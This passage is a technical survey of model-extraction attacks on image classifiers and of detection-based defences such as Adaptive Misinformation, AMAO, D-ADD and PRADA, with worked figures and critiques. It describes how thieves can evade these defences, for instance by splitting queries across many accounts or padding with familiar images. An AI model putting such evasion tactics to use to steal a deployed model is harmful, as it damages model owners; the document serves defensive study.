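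The quality of the clone depends on the surrogate data. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Queries from CIFAR-100 gave a clone with 93.5% accuracy, while photographs of house numbers gave at most 66.6% and handwritten digits at most 37.2%. The choice matters less for easy tasks such as classifying house numbers, where completely random inputs were enough to produce a clone with over 84% accuracy. For harder tasks, the surrogate images closest to the training data are the most useful, and OOD detectors are also the most likely to miss them.

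An attacker with a few real examples can multiply them by altering copies. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the standard method, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA). The attacker trains a first clone on the few real examples, labelled by the target. They then make a new version of each image x,

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x)),

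where L is the clone's loss on x and ε is the size of the step. This moves every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the clone do worse, so the new image usually lies nearer to a border between classes. (ODIN takes a similar step in the opposite direction, to raise confidence.) The attacker asks the target to label the new images, adds them to the collection, retrains the clone and repeats. The collection doubles each time, so 150 images become 9,600 after six rounds.

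Papernot and colleagues wanted a local substitute for preparing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The substitute doesn't have to be very accurate for that. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that JBDA works only on small data sets and describes KnockoffNets as simple to carry out and more effective.

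Data-free attacks need no images at all. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, together with the clone. The generator G tries to produce images on which the clone C and the target V disagree, while the clone tries to remove the disagreement:

min over C, max over G, of the average of L(V(G(z)), C(G(z))),

where z is the random input and L measures the difference between the two models' answers. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the target's answer changes as the image changes. They can't compute this from outside, so they estimate it by sending slightly altered images, which uses up many queries. Truong and colleagues needed 2 million queries to reach 99% of the target's accuracy on house numbers, and 20 million to reach 92% of it on CIFAR-10. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, developed a similar attack at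 about the same time. Both methods rely on soft labels, but *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) removed that requirement.

KnockoffNets typically needs thousands of queries instead of millions, which helps explain why researchers still use it as a standard test. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, uses it as one of two attacks in all its experiments.

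### Lower scores for stolen answers

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) linked the MSP to suspicious queries in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared its MSP on three groups of queries. CIFAR-10 test images represented honest customers, CIFAR-100 images represented a KnockoffNets attacker, and altered copies of CIFAR-10 images represented a JBDA attacker. Most honest queries had high scores, while those from both attacks were concentrated at lower values.

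Both results are expected. Separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 is an ordinary near-OOD test in which the outside images are called an attack. The JBDA images start out in-distribution, but the alteration pushes them towards a boundary between classes, where the MSP is low.

Kariyappa and Qureshi conclude that all existing attacks "invariably" use OOD queries. Their evidence for the MSP is a comparison of two attacks on one classifier. Their honest customers also had an advantage, because the test images came from the same source as the training data, and real customers' photographs rarely do. Their defence treats an OOD input as a sign that the user is malicious, whereas in the 2016 experiments a low MSP was only a reason to distrust the classifier's answer.

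### Adaptive Misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence answers every query, but gives false answers to the suspicious ones. A refusal would show the attacker which images to replace, while a false answer goes into the clone's training set and damages it. The owner prepares two models:

1. The main classifier f, which the owner trains with outlier exposure so that it gives low confidence to outside images.
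2. A "misinformation" model f̂, which the owner trains to be wrong.

The second model learns from the same labelled, in-distribution images as the first, but with the loss

−log(1 − f̂(x, y)),

where f̂(x, y) is the probability it gives to the correct class y. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 2.30. At 0.1 the loss is 0.11, and at 0 it is 0. The model is free to divide its probability among the wrong classes in any way.

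When a query x arrives, the owner runs f and compares the MSP with a threshold δ. The customer receives a mixture of the two models' outputs,

(1 − α) × f(x) + α × f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν × (MSP − δ))).

The formula for α is a reversed sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as the MSP rises past the threshold. The constant ν sets how steeply it falls, and Kariyappa and Qureshi used ν = 1,000 throughout. With a threshold of 0.60, this gives the following weights.

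| MSP | Weight of the main classifier | Weight of the misinformation model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.520 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.595 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.599 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.600 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.601 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.605 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.660 | 100% | 0% |

The paper describes the mechanism as a gradual switch, but with ν this large, nearly the whole change happens when the score is within 0.01 of the threshold. Almost every answer a customer receives therefore comes from only one of the two models.

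The defence can also mislead honest customers. In the earlier table of ten inputs, the cat behind a chair had an MSP of 0.52, below the threshold of 0.60. Suppose the main classifier gives this photograph probabilities of (0.52, 0.30, 0.18) for cat, dog and horse, and the misinformation model gives (0.01, 0.09, 0.90). The customer would be told that it shows a horse, with 90% confidence.

Such errors reduce the measured accuracy by less than their number, because the classifier is often already wrong about familiar images with a low MSP. If it is calibrated, it correctly classifies only 52% of the images it scores at 0.52, so replacing a hundred such answers with false ones loses about 52 correct answers. But the defence may also turn an openly uncertain answer into a confident false one, and accuracy doesn't measure that change in confidence. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that their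 defence is unsuitable for customers who use the probabilities in later processing.

They mistakenly write that lowering the threshold catches more OOD queries and also flags more honest ones. Their formula flags a query when its MSP is at or below the threshold, so the owner must *raise* the threshold to catch more. With the ten inputs, lowering it from 0.60 to 0.40 would leave only the teapot flagged. The preprint and the published version contain the same mistaken sentence, and an owner who followed it would weaken the defence.

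### How well the defence worked

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence on classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Flowers-17 (photographs of 17 kinds of flower). The KnockoffNets attacker could send 50,000 queries and trained a clone with the same architecture as the target. The attacker used images from ImageNet to copy the flower classifier.

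The main alternative was Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence by the team behind KnockoffNets. Like Adaptive Misinformation, it mixes true answers with misleading ones, but it does this for every query. It chooses the misleading part so that training on the result moves the clone's parameters as far as possible in the wrong direction, which requires several computationally intensive gradient calculations per query. Adaptive Misinformation needs less than twice the computation of an undefended model.

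On Flowers-17, Adaptive Misinformation reduced the clone's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning. Guessing would give about 6%. Both defended models classified 91.1% of honest queries correctly, so the comparison is fair. But the flower classifier's accuracy was 98.2% before the defence, so its error rate rose from 1.8% to 8.9%, almost five times as high. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 40% in the clone's accuracy, with a loss of less than half a percentage point in the defended model's accuracy. That small loss can't apply to the threshold that produced the 14.3%.

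As the owner strengthened Prediction Poisoning, the target's own accuracy eventually fell to 0%, while the clones of the digit and flower classifiers stayed close to 50%. Kariyappa and Qureshi attribute this to the remaining correlation between the poisoned answers and the true ones, which a clone can still learn from. A defence that uses a separate misinformation model avoids this problem because that model's output isn't a distorted copy of the true answer. They also tested a defence that changes the probabilities but never the top class. It hardly helped, because the attacker could train on the top class alone.

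Adaptive Misinformation had a smaller advantage against JBDA. JBDA's clones were less accurate than those from KnockoffNets to begin with, and when the attacker trained on hard labels, Adaptive Misinformation only matched or slightly outperformed Prediction Poisoning.

An ablation study also tested how much each part of the defence contributed by changing or removing it. On the digit classifier, replacing the misinformation model with an untrained network worsened the trade-off between the target's accuracy and the clone's. Training a model to be wrong therefore helps, even though the queries it answers are mostly unlike its training data. Removing the detector and giving every query the same mixture of the two models made the target's accuracy drop steeply, while the clone's remained high.

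On FashionMNIST, much of the protection came from outlier exposure and would have existed without any threshold on the MSP. An attacker who copied an ordinary, undefended classifier got a clone with 65.87% accuracy. When the target had been trained with outlier exposure, the clone reached only 39.47%, even though the owner had not yet flagged any queries or given any false answers. A classifier trained this way returns nearly uniform probabilities for out-of-distribution images, which give a clone little to learn from.

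A later comparison gives less favourable results. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, reported the following accuracies for clones made with KnockoffNets.

| Target model | Clone without a defence | Clone under Adaptive Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2% | 83.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 48.7% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Flowers-17 | 82.4% | 27.2% |

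The defence still worked well for flowers, where the surrogate queries were photographs of rooms. It reduced the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy by only 10 points and had no effect for CIFAR-100, where the attacker used images from the other CIFAR set. This fits the OOD detection results, since the two sets are near-OOD for each other. Mei and colleagues were introducing a rival defence, and their table is not an exact replication because several of their surrogate data sets differ from the original ones.

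### Attackers who know about the defence

Kariyappa and Qureshi consider two ways in which an informed attacker might respond, though they answer with arguments and not with experiments.

The attacker might copy the whole system, including the defence. In their preprint, they concede that this would work with unlimited queries. They argue that with a limited number, only the few queries that pass the detector would get true answers, so the attacker would need far more queries to build a good clone. Sending so many OOD queries would also make the attacker conspicuous, and the owner could block the account.

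The attacker might also try to work out which answers are true. The main classifier answers only when its MSP is above the threshold, so an answer with a top probability well below the threshold must have come from the misinformation model. An attacker who can guess the threshold can discard such answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that this would still leave the attacker with few usable answers. They add that the owner could flatten the main classifier's probabilities or sharpen those of the misinformation model until both had the same distribution of MSP. Flattening would make the probabilities less useful to honest customers, while sharpening would give customers flagged by mistake false answers with even higher confidence.

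Both replies assume that an attacker can't easily find queries that pass the detector. Yet Orekondy and colleagues had already described a version of KnockoffNets in which the attacker searches for something similar. The attacker uses up to three rewards to learn which categories of image are worth sending, instead of drawing images at random. One favours answers that together cover many classes, and another favours images on which the clone and the target disagree. The third is the difference between the target's two highest probabilities, on the theory that a confident answer indicates the kind of image the target was trained on. Since the MSP is at least as large as this difference, an image that scores 0.9 on the third reward has an MSP of at least 0.9.

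An attacker using that reward looks for exactly the images that a threshold on the MSP would accept. Adaptive Misinformation would interfere with the search, because a confident false answer would earn the same reward as a confident true one. The replies to informed attackers don't establish how much this would protect the model, which would have to be tested.

### AMAO and the rating of customers

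In *A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a larger system, AMAO, which uses the MSP to judge customers as well as single queries. They were concerned that many malicious queries have a high MSP. On a digit classifier, this was especially true of images from two attacks that use adversarial alterations. One of them, JBDA-TR, is a variant of JBDA that pushes each image towards a randomly chosen class instead of just away from its own. Such an image can cross the decision boundary and end up well inside the new class, where the MSP is high again.

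Jiang and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature T before computing the MSP. They explain that a higher temperature reduces overconfidence, though it improves detection only where it changes the order of the scores. In their tests, the scaled MSP detected all types of malicious query more accurately than the detector from Adaptive Misinformation.

AMAO then rates each customer by the share of their queries that it has flagged:

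suspicion = number of flagged queries / total number of queries.

Jiang and colleagues advise waiting until a customer has sent more than about 50 queries, because the share is unreliable before that. A single unusual photograph therefore does little harm to an honest customer, whereas Adaptive Misinformation would immediately give that customer a false answer.

The rest of the system works as follows:

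1. Before deployment, the owner trains the classifier on adversarial examples, which makes it harder for an attacker to produce informative altered images.
2. Once a customer's suspicion passes a limit, the owner falsifies one answer in every group of M queries, with M = 16 in the main experiments.
3. To do the most damage, the owner picks the query with the largest difference between its highest and lowest probabilities, and swaps those two.
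4. If the customer later sends a similar image, the system repeats the false answer, so that a comparison doesn't expose it.
5. If a suspected copy of the model appears, the owner checks whether it reproduces the false answers. This would be evidence of theft, since an independent model is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

Step 3 is hard because the owner must answer each query before the next one arrives. AMAO uses a rule from optimal stopping theory. It lets roughly the first M/e queries of a group pass, where e is about 2.72, and then falsifies the answer to the next query with a larger difference than any before it. If none appears, it falsifies the answer to the last query in the group.

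The two defences therefore choose which answers to falsify in opposite ways. Adaptive Misinformation falsifies the answers with the lowest MSP. AMAO uses low scores to identify a suspicious customer, but then falsifies some of the classifier's most confident answers, because falsifying those misleads the clone most.

### Hiding among honest queries

A thief can lower their suspicion score by also sending familiar images. Jiang and colleagues argue that this would take too many queries. They assume that the detector catches 80% of malicious queries and that the limit on the suspicion score is 0.1. Malicious queries can then make up at most 12.5% of the total, since 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the thief needs "about 10 times" as many queries, but their assumptions give eight times as many, because 1 / 0.125 = 8.

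The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Some of the honest queries will have a low MSP too, and they count towards the same total. If m is the share of malicious queries, the expected suspicion is

m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR,

with malicious queries as the positive class. Setting this equal to 0.1, with a TPR of 80%, gives the following results.

| Honest queries wrongly flagged | Largest safe share of malicious queries | Total queries for each malicious one |
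|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 8 |
| 2% | 10.3% | 9.8 |
| 5% | 6.7% | 15 |
| 10% | 0% | no amount is enough |

False alarms make hiding harder, and at a rate of 2% the estimate of ten happens to be about right. But they also affect honest customers. In the last row, a customer who has never sent a malicious query has an expected suspicion of 0.1, which is already the limit. Even at a false-alarm rate of 5%, if false alarms are independent, about 4% of honest customers would have more than five of their first 50 queries flagged. This problem shrinks as a customer sends more queries, unless their images are consistently unusual. A customer whose camera produces dark pictures might have 15% of them flagged however many they send.

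An eightfold cost also seems unlikely to deter a thief. If the $30 attack on a commercial service had needed eight times as many queries at the same price per query, it would have cost $240. Jiang and colleagues add that an attacker with limited data couldn't find so many familiar images. But their suspicion score counts queries, not distinct images, so the formula doesn't prevent a thief from sending the same few familiar images repeatedly.

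They also present AMAO as robust against thieves who split their queries among several accounts, because it judges each query separately. That holds for flagging single queries, but a customer's rating is reliable only after more than 50 queries. A thief who spread 50,000 queries evenly over 1,000 accounts could therefore finish before any rating became reliable.

### The appeal of a non-parametric detector

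Mei and colleagues call the MSP a non-parametric detector. In statistics, a non-parametric method usually does not assume a particular family of distributions, such as the normal. Mei and colleagues use the term more loosely, applying it even to their own detector, which models each class with a normal distribution. A non-parametric detector in their sense has no learned parameters of its own and needs no examples of malicious queries. They contrast these detectors with those that have learnable parameters, which need additional training and depend heavily on malicious queries collected in advance.

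The MSP is about the simplest detector of this kind. It needs only the probabilities that the classifier already computes for every query, and the model's owner can add it to a deployed model, or remove it, without retraining. It works even when customers receive only hard labels, because the owner still has the probabilities.

A threshold on the MSP can be set without malicious examples, which are hard to collect and soon out of date. A detector trained on queries from KnockoffNets may fail on images from a generator invented after it was trained. The MSP threshold isn't tied to any particular attack, but it can only catch attacks whose queries lower the classifier's confidence.

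Finally, the MSP can be used without a record of each customer's queries. Some defences, such as PRADA, examine the distances between a customer's successive queries, so the owner has to store past queries and link them to accounts. Kariyappa and Qureshi object that this makes the defence hard to scale, and that thieves can evade it by coordinating across several accounts. The MSP is computed for each query separately, so spreading queries across accounts doesn't change their scores.

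These advantages belong to the bare threshold, and the two defences built on it give up several of them.

| | MSP threshold alone | Adaptive Misinformation | AMAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None beyond the original classifier | Classifier retrained with outliers, plus a second model | Classifier retrained on adversarial examples |
| Outside data | None | A set of outliers | 100 malicious queries |
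| Records of customers | None | None | Share of queries flagged, and false answers given |
| Settings for the detector | Threshold | Threshold | Temperature, threshold and limit on suspicion |

Training Adaptive Misinformation requires no malicious queries, but the owner must choose outliers that prepare the classifier for whatever an attacker might send. Kariyappa and Qureshi took the outliers and the attacker's queries from different data sets. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, the outliers came from ImageNet and the queries from CIFAR-100. This test is more realistic than one in which the owner trains on the attacker's own images. Mei and colleagues nonetheless list the need for outside data and retraining among the defence's limitations.

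AMAO depends directly on malicious examples. Jiang and colleagues assume that the owner has 100 malicious samples from the three attacks they test, and use them with honest queries to choose the temperature and threshold. They report that settings chosen for one attack also work well on the other two. This is encouraging, but all three attacks were known in advance, and two of them alter images in related ways. An owner who has never detected an attack would have to simulate attacks to obtain the samples.

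Even MSP alone requires a threshold. Kariyappa and Qureshi let the model's owner decide how much accuracy to give up and set the threshold to match, which takes only familiar, labelled images. Mei and colleagues use a similar rule for their detector. Such a rule controls the harm to honest customers as long as their queries resemble the images used to set the threshold. It doesn't determine how many malicious queries the detector catches, because that depends on the data the thief sends.

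## The assumptions behind flagging unfamiliar queries, tested one by one

An owner who treats unfamiliar queries as suspicious relies on five premises:

1. The attacker has little or no data like the training data.
2. The attacker's queries are therefore out-of-distribution.
3. Out-of-distribution queries get a low MSP.
4. Honest customers' queries get a high MSP.
5. One query is enough to tell an attacker from an honest customer.

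The first two assumptions are about people, so improving the detector cannot make them true. The rest are about the detector's scores, and several teams have tested them.

### Attackers who hold the right data

Mei and colleagues defend the first premise with the earlier argument that someone with enough data from the right source has little need to steal a model. That holds for an attacker with plenty of labelled examples, but labels are often the expensive part. A company might own thousands of eye photographs that no specialist has graded, and a disease classifier behind an API would grade them for the price of the queries.

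In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) describe the strongest adversary they consider realistic, one with a large collection of unlabelled data and a rough idea of what the training data looked like. They argue that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker lacks such data, because public data sets, search engines and data vendors supply it for almost any domain.

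Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, call the assumption that attackers' queries are out-of-distribution "increasingly unreliable". Developers now train large models on broad public data, and attackers can collect similar data even if a company keeps its own training images secret. Cheng and colleagues argue this point more than they test it, since most of their experiments use data-free attacks.

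The research literature is a poor guide to how common such attackers are. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers. About half used images from a different domain, a third used original training data, and only 18% used other images from the same domain, though they consider this last case "highly plausible" and potentially the most threatening. Kariyappa and Qureshi's statement that existing attacks invariably use OOD queries described the attacks researchers had tried.

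Oliynyk and colleagues then ran the neglected attack on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their attacker received only hard labels, could send at most 45,000 queries, and took images from CINIC-10, another collection with the same ten classes. They report that the theft was highly effective, even though these images were noticeably more complex than those in CIFAR-10. They also used the image generator Stable Diffusion to imitate such a collection. This attack performed about as well as earlier data-free ones while using roughly a hundredth of the queries, so an attacker with no suitable photographs can generate some.

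Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that gives some idea of how much real data would make model theft pointless. It appears in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, the shorter conference version of *D-ADD*. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.3% accuracy.

| Real images the attacker holds | Clone from the real images alone | Clone from real and surrogate images, no defence |
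|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35.8% | 87.1% |
| 5,000 | 70.8% | 89.3% |

With 5,000 real images, a tenth the size of the training set, the attacker still gains 18 points by also sending surrogate queries, so a moderate amount of real data doesn't remove the motive to steal. The table also partly supports the defenders, because an attacker with only 500 real images depends heavily on surrogate queries, which a detector has some chance of catching.

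### Queries that match the training data

If the attacker's images come from the same distribution as the honest customers' images, no test that looks at one query at a time can tell the two groups apart. In the earlier notation, p_out(x) equals p_in(x) for every x, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. Any rule then flags both groups at the same rate, and its AUROC is 50%. Atli and colleagues argue, without running the experiment, that this limit applies to every method that looks for out-of-distribution queries. The argument does not depend on an experiment, but it does not show how many attackers come close to the limit.

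An attacker's queries can also resemble the training data by accident. Atli and colleagues trained a separate detector to distinguish the model owner's images from ImageNet images. The detector worked very well for a traffic sign classifier, because ImageNet lacks traffic signs. For a classifier of 256 kinds of everyday object, many of them also ImageNet classes, it caught 63% of the attacker's ImageNet queries but wrongly flagged 44% of honest queries. They conclude that such defences suit specialised models better than general ones.

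Mei and colleagues respond by assuming only that honest queries are, overall, more similar to the training data than malicious ones, and that the classifier's features capture the difference. They call this their "fundamental assumption" and say that the problem can't be solved without it. It is easier to satisfy than a requirement that every malicious query be out-of-distribution, but it can still be false. For example, a thief might download clean product photographs while the honest customers send dark pictures from their phones. *T2S* (2026), a paper on watermarking models, says that defences that alter answers to suspicious queries make the same comparison, and notes that identifying malicious users is difficult in practice.

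Cheng and colleagues give up detection and treat every customer the same way. Their defence, MISLEADER, replaces the deployed classifier with three networks and averages their probabilities. They train each network to agree with the original classifier on familiar images and to be hard to copy. During training, cropped, flipped and recoloured versions of the training images represent the thief's queries.

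This protects much less when customers receive hard labels. MISLEADER reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 clone from 87% to 41% against a data-free attack with soft labels, but only from 85% to 71% against one with hard labels. D-ADD, which detects suspicious accounts and gives them random labels, reduced the clone's accuracy from 89% to 11% against the same hard-label attack, though in a different experimental setting. An owner who can't tell thieves from other customers has to give everyone a useful top class, and a thief can train a clone on that. Detection is therefore very useful when its assumptions hold.

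### Unfamiliar queries with high scores

Mei and colleagues tested the plain MSP on KnockoffNets queries to five classifiers, with each classifier's own test images as the honest queries.

| Target model | Target's accuracy | Attacker's images | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.2% | FashionMNIST | 98.65% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 86.1% | MNIST | 59.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | CIFAR-100 | 89.14% |
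| CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | CIFAR-10 | 76.79% |
| Flowers-17 | 88.8% | Rooms | 84.41% |

The first two rows use the same two collections with their roles exchanged. Clothing is easy to detect with a digit classifier, but digits are almost undetectable with a clothing classifier. So the score depends on more than how different the two kinds of image are. A likely reason is that shirts, pullovers and coats resemble each other, so the clothing classifier often gives its own images a low MSP. It may also give a high MSP to digits that share a feature with one garment, such as a narrow upright shape. The energy score had the same weakness, with an AUROC of 71% for digits sent to the clothing classifier.

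Atli and colleagues ran a similar test with larger networks. The table shows the share of ImageNet queries that each method caught. The thresholds for the MSP and the Mahalanobis score flagged 5% of honest queries, while the trained detector had its own false-alarm rate.

| Target model | MSP | Mahalanobis | Trained detector (honest queries flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 77% | 89% | 99% (1%) |
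| Bird species | 39% | 12% | 93% (7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 91% | 96% (4%) |
| Everyday objects | 13% | 5% | 63% (44%) |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5% | 99% | 99% (1%) |

In the last row, the MSP caught only 5% of queries, no more than it would have caught by flagging them at random, even though ImageNet contains nothing like a photograph of a retina and two other methods caught nearly every query. The eye classifier is right only 71% of the time and must often split its probability between neighbouring grades of disease, so images from honest users probably get low scores too.

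The trained detector had the advantage of learning from other ImageNet images. It did almost as well on queries from OpenImages, a different general collection, so it had not just memorised one source. But it still had to be trained on examples of the kind of general photograph attackers might use.

The type of attack also matters. *SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared its method, also called SAME, with a confidence detector whose classifier had been trained with outlier exposure. This training should make unfamiliar images score lower.

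| AUROC | JBDA | KnockoffNets | Data-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, confidence detector | 58.70% | 91.78% | 100.00% |
| MNIST, SAME | 93.30% | 99.37% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10, confidence detector | 74.53% | 77.38% | 74.02% |
| CIFAR-10, SAME | 80.89% | 84.03% | 97.64% |

The attackers sent 1,000 queries to the MNIST model and 6,000 to the CIFAR-10 model. On MNIST, the confidence detector did little better than guessing at detecting JBDA queries, which are slightly altered copies of real digits. The detector had been trained using outlier exposure, with Japanese characters as the outliers, and these don't resemble altered digits. Xie and colleagues warn that such detectors do badly when the training outliers differ from the real malicious queries.

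SAME looks for two other signs of trouble. It hides part of the query, reconstructs the whole image with a network trained on familiar images, and measures the error. This works for surrogate and generated images, but an altered digit is nearly as easy to reconstruct as a real one. SAME therefore passes the reconstruction to a second classifier and compares its answer with the original classifier's answer to the query. Reconstruction tends to remove the alteration, so the two answers disagree. The score is

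S(x) = α × (reconstruction error) + (1 − α) × (disagreement between the answers),

where α sets the balance. Its results suggest that no one symptom identifies all attacks. (The paper's text gives SAME an AUROC of 92.53% against KnockoffNets on CIFAR-10, but its table gives 84.03%.)

### Honest customers with unfamiliar images

In the tests above, the honest customers sent test images from the same source as the training data. Mei and colleagues call this setting overly idealised and repeated their experiment with more realistic customers. For the digit classifier, the honest queries came from USPS, a set of lower-resolution digits from a different source. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, they came from STL-10, which has nine of the same ten classes in larger and more varied pictures.

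| Target model | Honest queries | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST test images | 98.65% |
| MNIST | USPS digits | 81.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 89.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 pictures | 77.41% |

The attacker's images were the same in each pair of rows, so the entire drop in AUROC came from honest queries moving closer to malicious ones. When customers sent images from only three of the classes, the AUROC fell only slightly further, to 81.55% for digits and 76.84% for pictures, as we would expect from a score computed separately for each image.

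If USPS digits generally score lower than MNIST digits, a threshold that flags 5% of MNIST digits will flag more than 5% of USPS digits. Mei and colleagues don't report how many more.

Whether a query is malicious also depends on who sends it. In the MNIST test by Xie and colleagues, the KnockoffNets attacker sent handwritten digits from another collection, EMNIST. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, honest customers sent digits from another collection. Rejecting such digits would therefore count as a correct detection in the first experiment and a false alarm in the second. The images alone can't show which treatment is right, because an attacker and an honest customer, such as a post office, may both have handwritten digits to classify.

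One reply is that a good commercial classifier should already handle changes in background or resolution. Its internal features for a shifted picture of a dog should therefore stay close to those for familiar dogs, and a detector based on those features should accept the picture. This is a reason to use features rather than the MSP, and Mei and colleagues use it to support their own detector. Another reply is to compare queries with each other instead of with the training data.

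### PRADA and the distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduces a detector of the same name that examines the stream of queries from one client for signs that they are synthetic, rather than deciding whether a single query is malicious. The idea is that distances between natural images roughly follow a normal distribution, while distances between synthetic queries often don't.

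JBDA, for example, changes every pixel of an image by the same amount, so the new image lies at a fixed distance from the old one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each one changes by 0.1, the distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, whichever digit the image shows. A thief who makes thousands of queries this way produces a spike at 2.8 in the distribution of distances.

PRADA works as follows:

1. For each new query, find the earlier queries that the classifier assigned to the same class, and record the distance to the nearest. To save memory, PRADA keeps only queries that are not too close to those it already has.
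2. Once it has more than 100 distances, discard any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Compute the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which is near 1 for values that follow a normal distribution and lower for values that don't.
4. Raise an alarm if W is below a threshold.

On an MNIST classifier, PRADA detected JBDA after 120 queries, the first 100 of which were real digits, and raised no false alarms. It also accepted honest clients who sent USPS digits, which is consistent with its design, since it does not consider where images come from. Juuti and colleagues treated clients as honest even if they sent random pixels.

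PRADA had more trouble with traffic signs. One attack took larger steps, and the distances between its queries happened to look natural. PRADA caught it only with a stricter threshold, which also raised many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car. The car photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached, so its queries came in tight clusters. The right threshold therefore depends on the way honest customers use the model.

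PRADA is also poorly suited to detecting KnockoffNets, whose queries are natural photographs with natural distances between them. For CIFAR-100 images sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier, Mei and colleagues measured an AUROC of 42% for PRADA, which is worse than guessing, and 89% for the MSP. The result was reversed for JBDA on MNIST, where PRADA succeeded and the confidence detector nearly failed, so neither method works well against both attacks.

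*Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested PRADA against seven data-free attacks on CIFAR-10. In batches of 500 queries, PRADA flagged between 13% and 32% of malicious batches and 34% of honest ones. It flagged no batches of 50, malicious or honest, because it doesn't begin testing until it has over 100 distances. FDINet, which compares a client's queries with the training data using the classifier's internal activations, caught at least 95% of the malicious batches of 500 with 2% false alarms. Examining many queries together can therefore work very well, if the detector measures something that the attack changes.

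### Account windows

D-ADD also judges accounts, but it compares each account's recent queries with the training data. For every class, the owner stores the mean and covariance of the features of the training images. The system keeps a sliding window of the last N queries from each account and groups them by predicted class. It then measures how far each group is from the training images of that class. With a single feature, the distance would be

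d = (μ_train − μ_account)² + (σ_train − σ_account)²,

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. The full version, known as the squared Fréchet distance, does the same for many features at once. The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries in each group. If it exceeds a threshold, the customer receives a random label.

The second term detects differences that no single query can reveal. Suppose training images of dogs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on some feature, while the pictures an account sends as "dogs" have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Many of these pictures would look ordinary one at a time, but as a group they are at a distance of 4 from the training images.

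| Target model | Honest queries | MSP, one query | D-ADD's detector (window) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Test images | 98.65% | 100.00% (8) |
| FashionMNIST | Test images | 59.90% | 100.00% (8) |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images | 89.14% | 100.00% (8) |
| CIFAR-100 | Test images | 76.79% | 97.93% (256) |
| MNIST | USPS digits | 81.89% | 98.12% (16) |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 pictures | 77.41% | 99.76% (16) |

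These AUROCs are impressive, but the comparison gives one detector a single query and the other a whole window. Averaging any informative score over a window makes it more reliable. If honest and malicious scores follow normal distributions with the same variance, and queries are independent, averaging N of them changes the AUROC from A to

Φ(√N × Φ⁻¹(A)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the MSP on CIFAR-10, A is 89%, and a window of eight would raise it to more than 99.9%. For the clothing classifier, A is 60% and the same window would give only about 76%, compared with 100% for D-ADD. MSP scores aren't normally distributed, so these are rough estimates. They suggest that the window alone could explain D-ADD's advantage on CIFAR-10, while on clothing the features contribute a lot. A fair test would average the MSP over the same window, and Mei and colleagues don't report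 one.

The longer version of their paper adds an adjustment for honest customers with shifted images. It moves each feature vector f part of the way towards the centres of the classes that the classifier considers likely:

f_new = (1 − α) × f + α × (p₁μ₁ + … + pₙμₙ).

With this change, a window of 32 was enough for an AUROC of 98.84% on CIFAR-100. But the adjustment uses the class probabilities, so an unfamiliar image that gets a confident label will also move towards a familiar class. For STL-10 customers, the AUROC fell slightly, to 99.04%.

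A thief might try to disguise an account by mixing real images with surrogate ones. When a tenth of the queries sent to a model defended by D-ADD were real CIFAR-10 images, the clone reached only 26% accuracy, compared with 71% using those 5,000 real images alone. Mei and colleagues count this as a success because mixing leaves the thief worse off. But the thief could send only the real images, which D-ADD isn't designed to flag, and still get 71%.

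### Attackers with many accounts

A detector that relies on accounts works only if queries from the same source can be linked. Juuti and colleagues concede that a thief with enough clients can evade PRADA. It begins testing an account only after 100 distances, so 50,000 queries spread over about 500 accounts would never trigger it. They estimate that a thief who stayed on one account would instead have to add three to ten dummy queries for each useful one to make the distances look normal, and several simple ways of producing such dummies failed.

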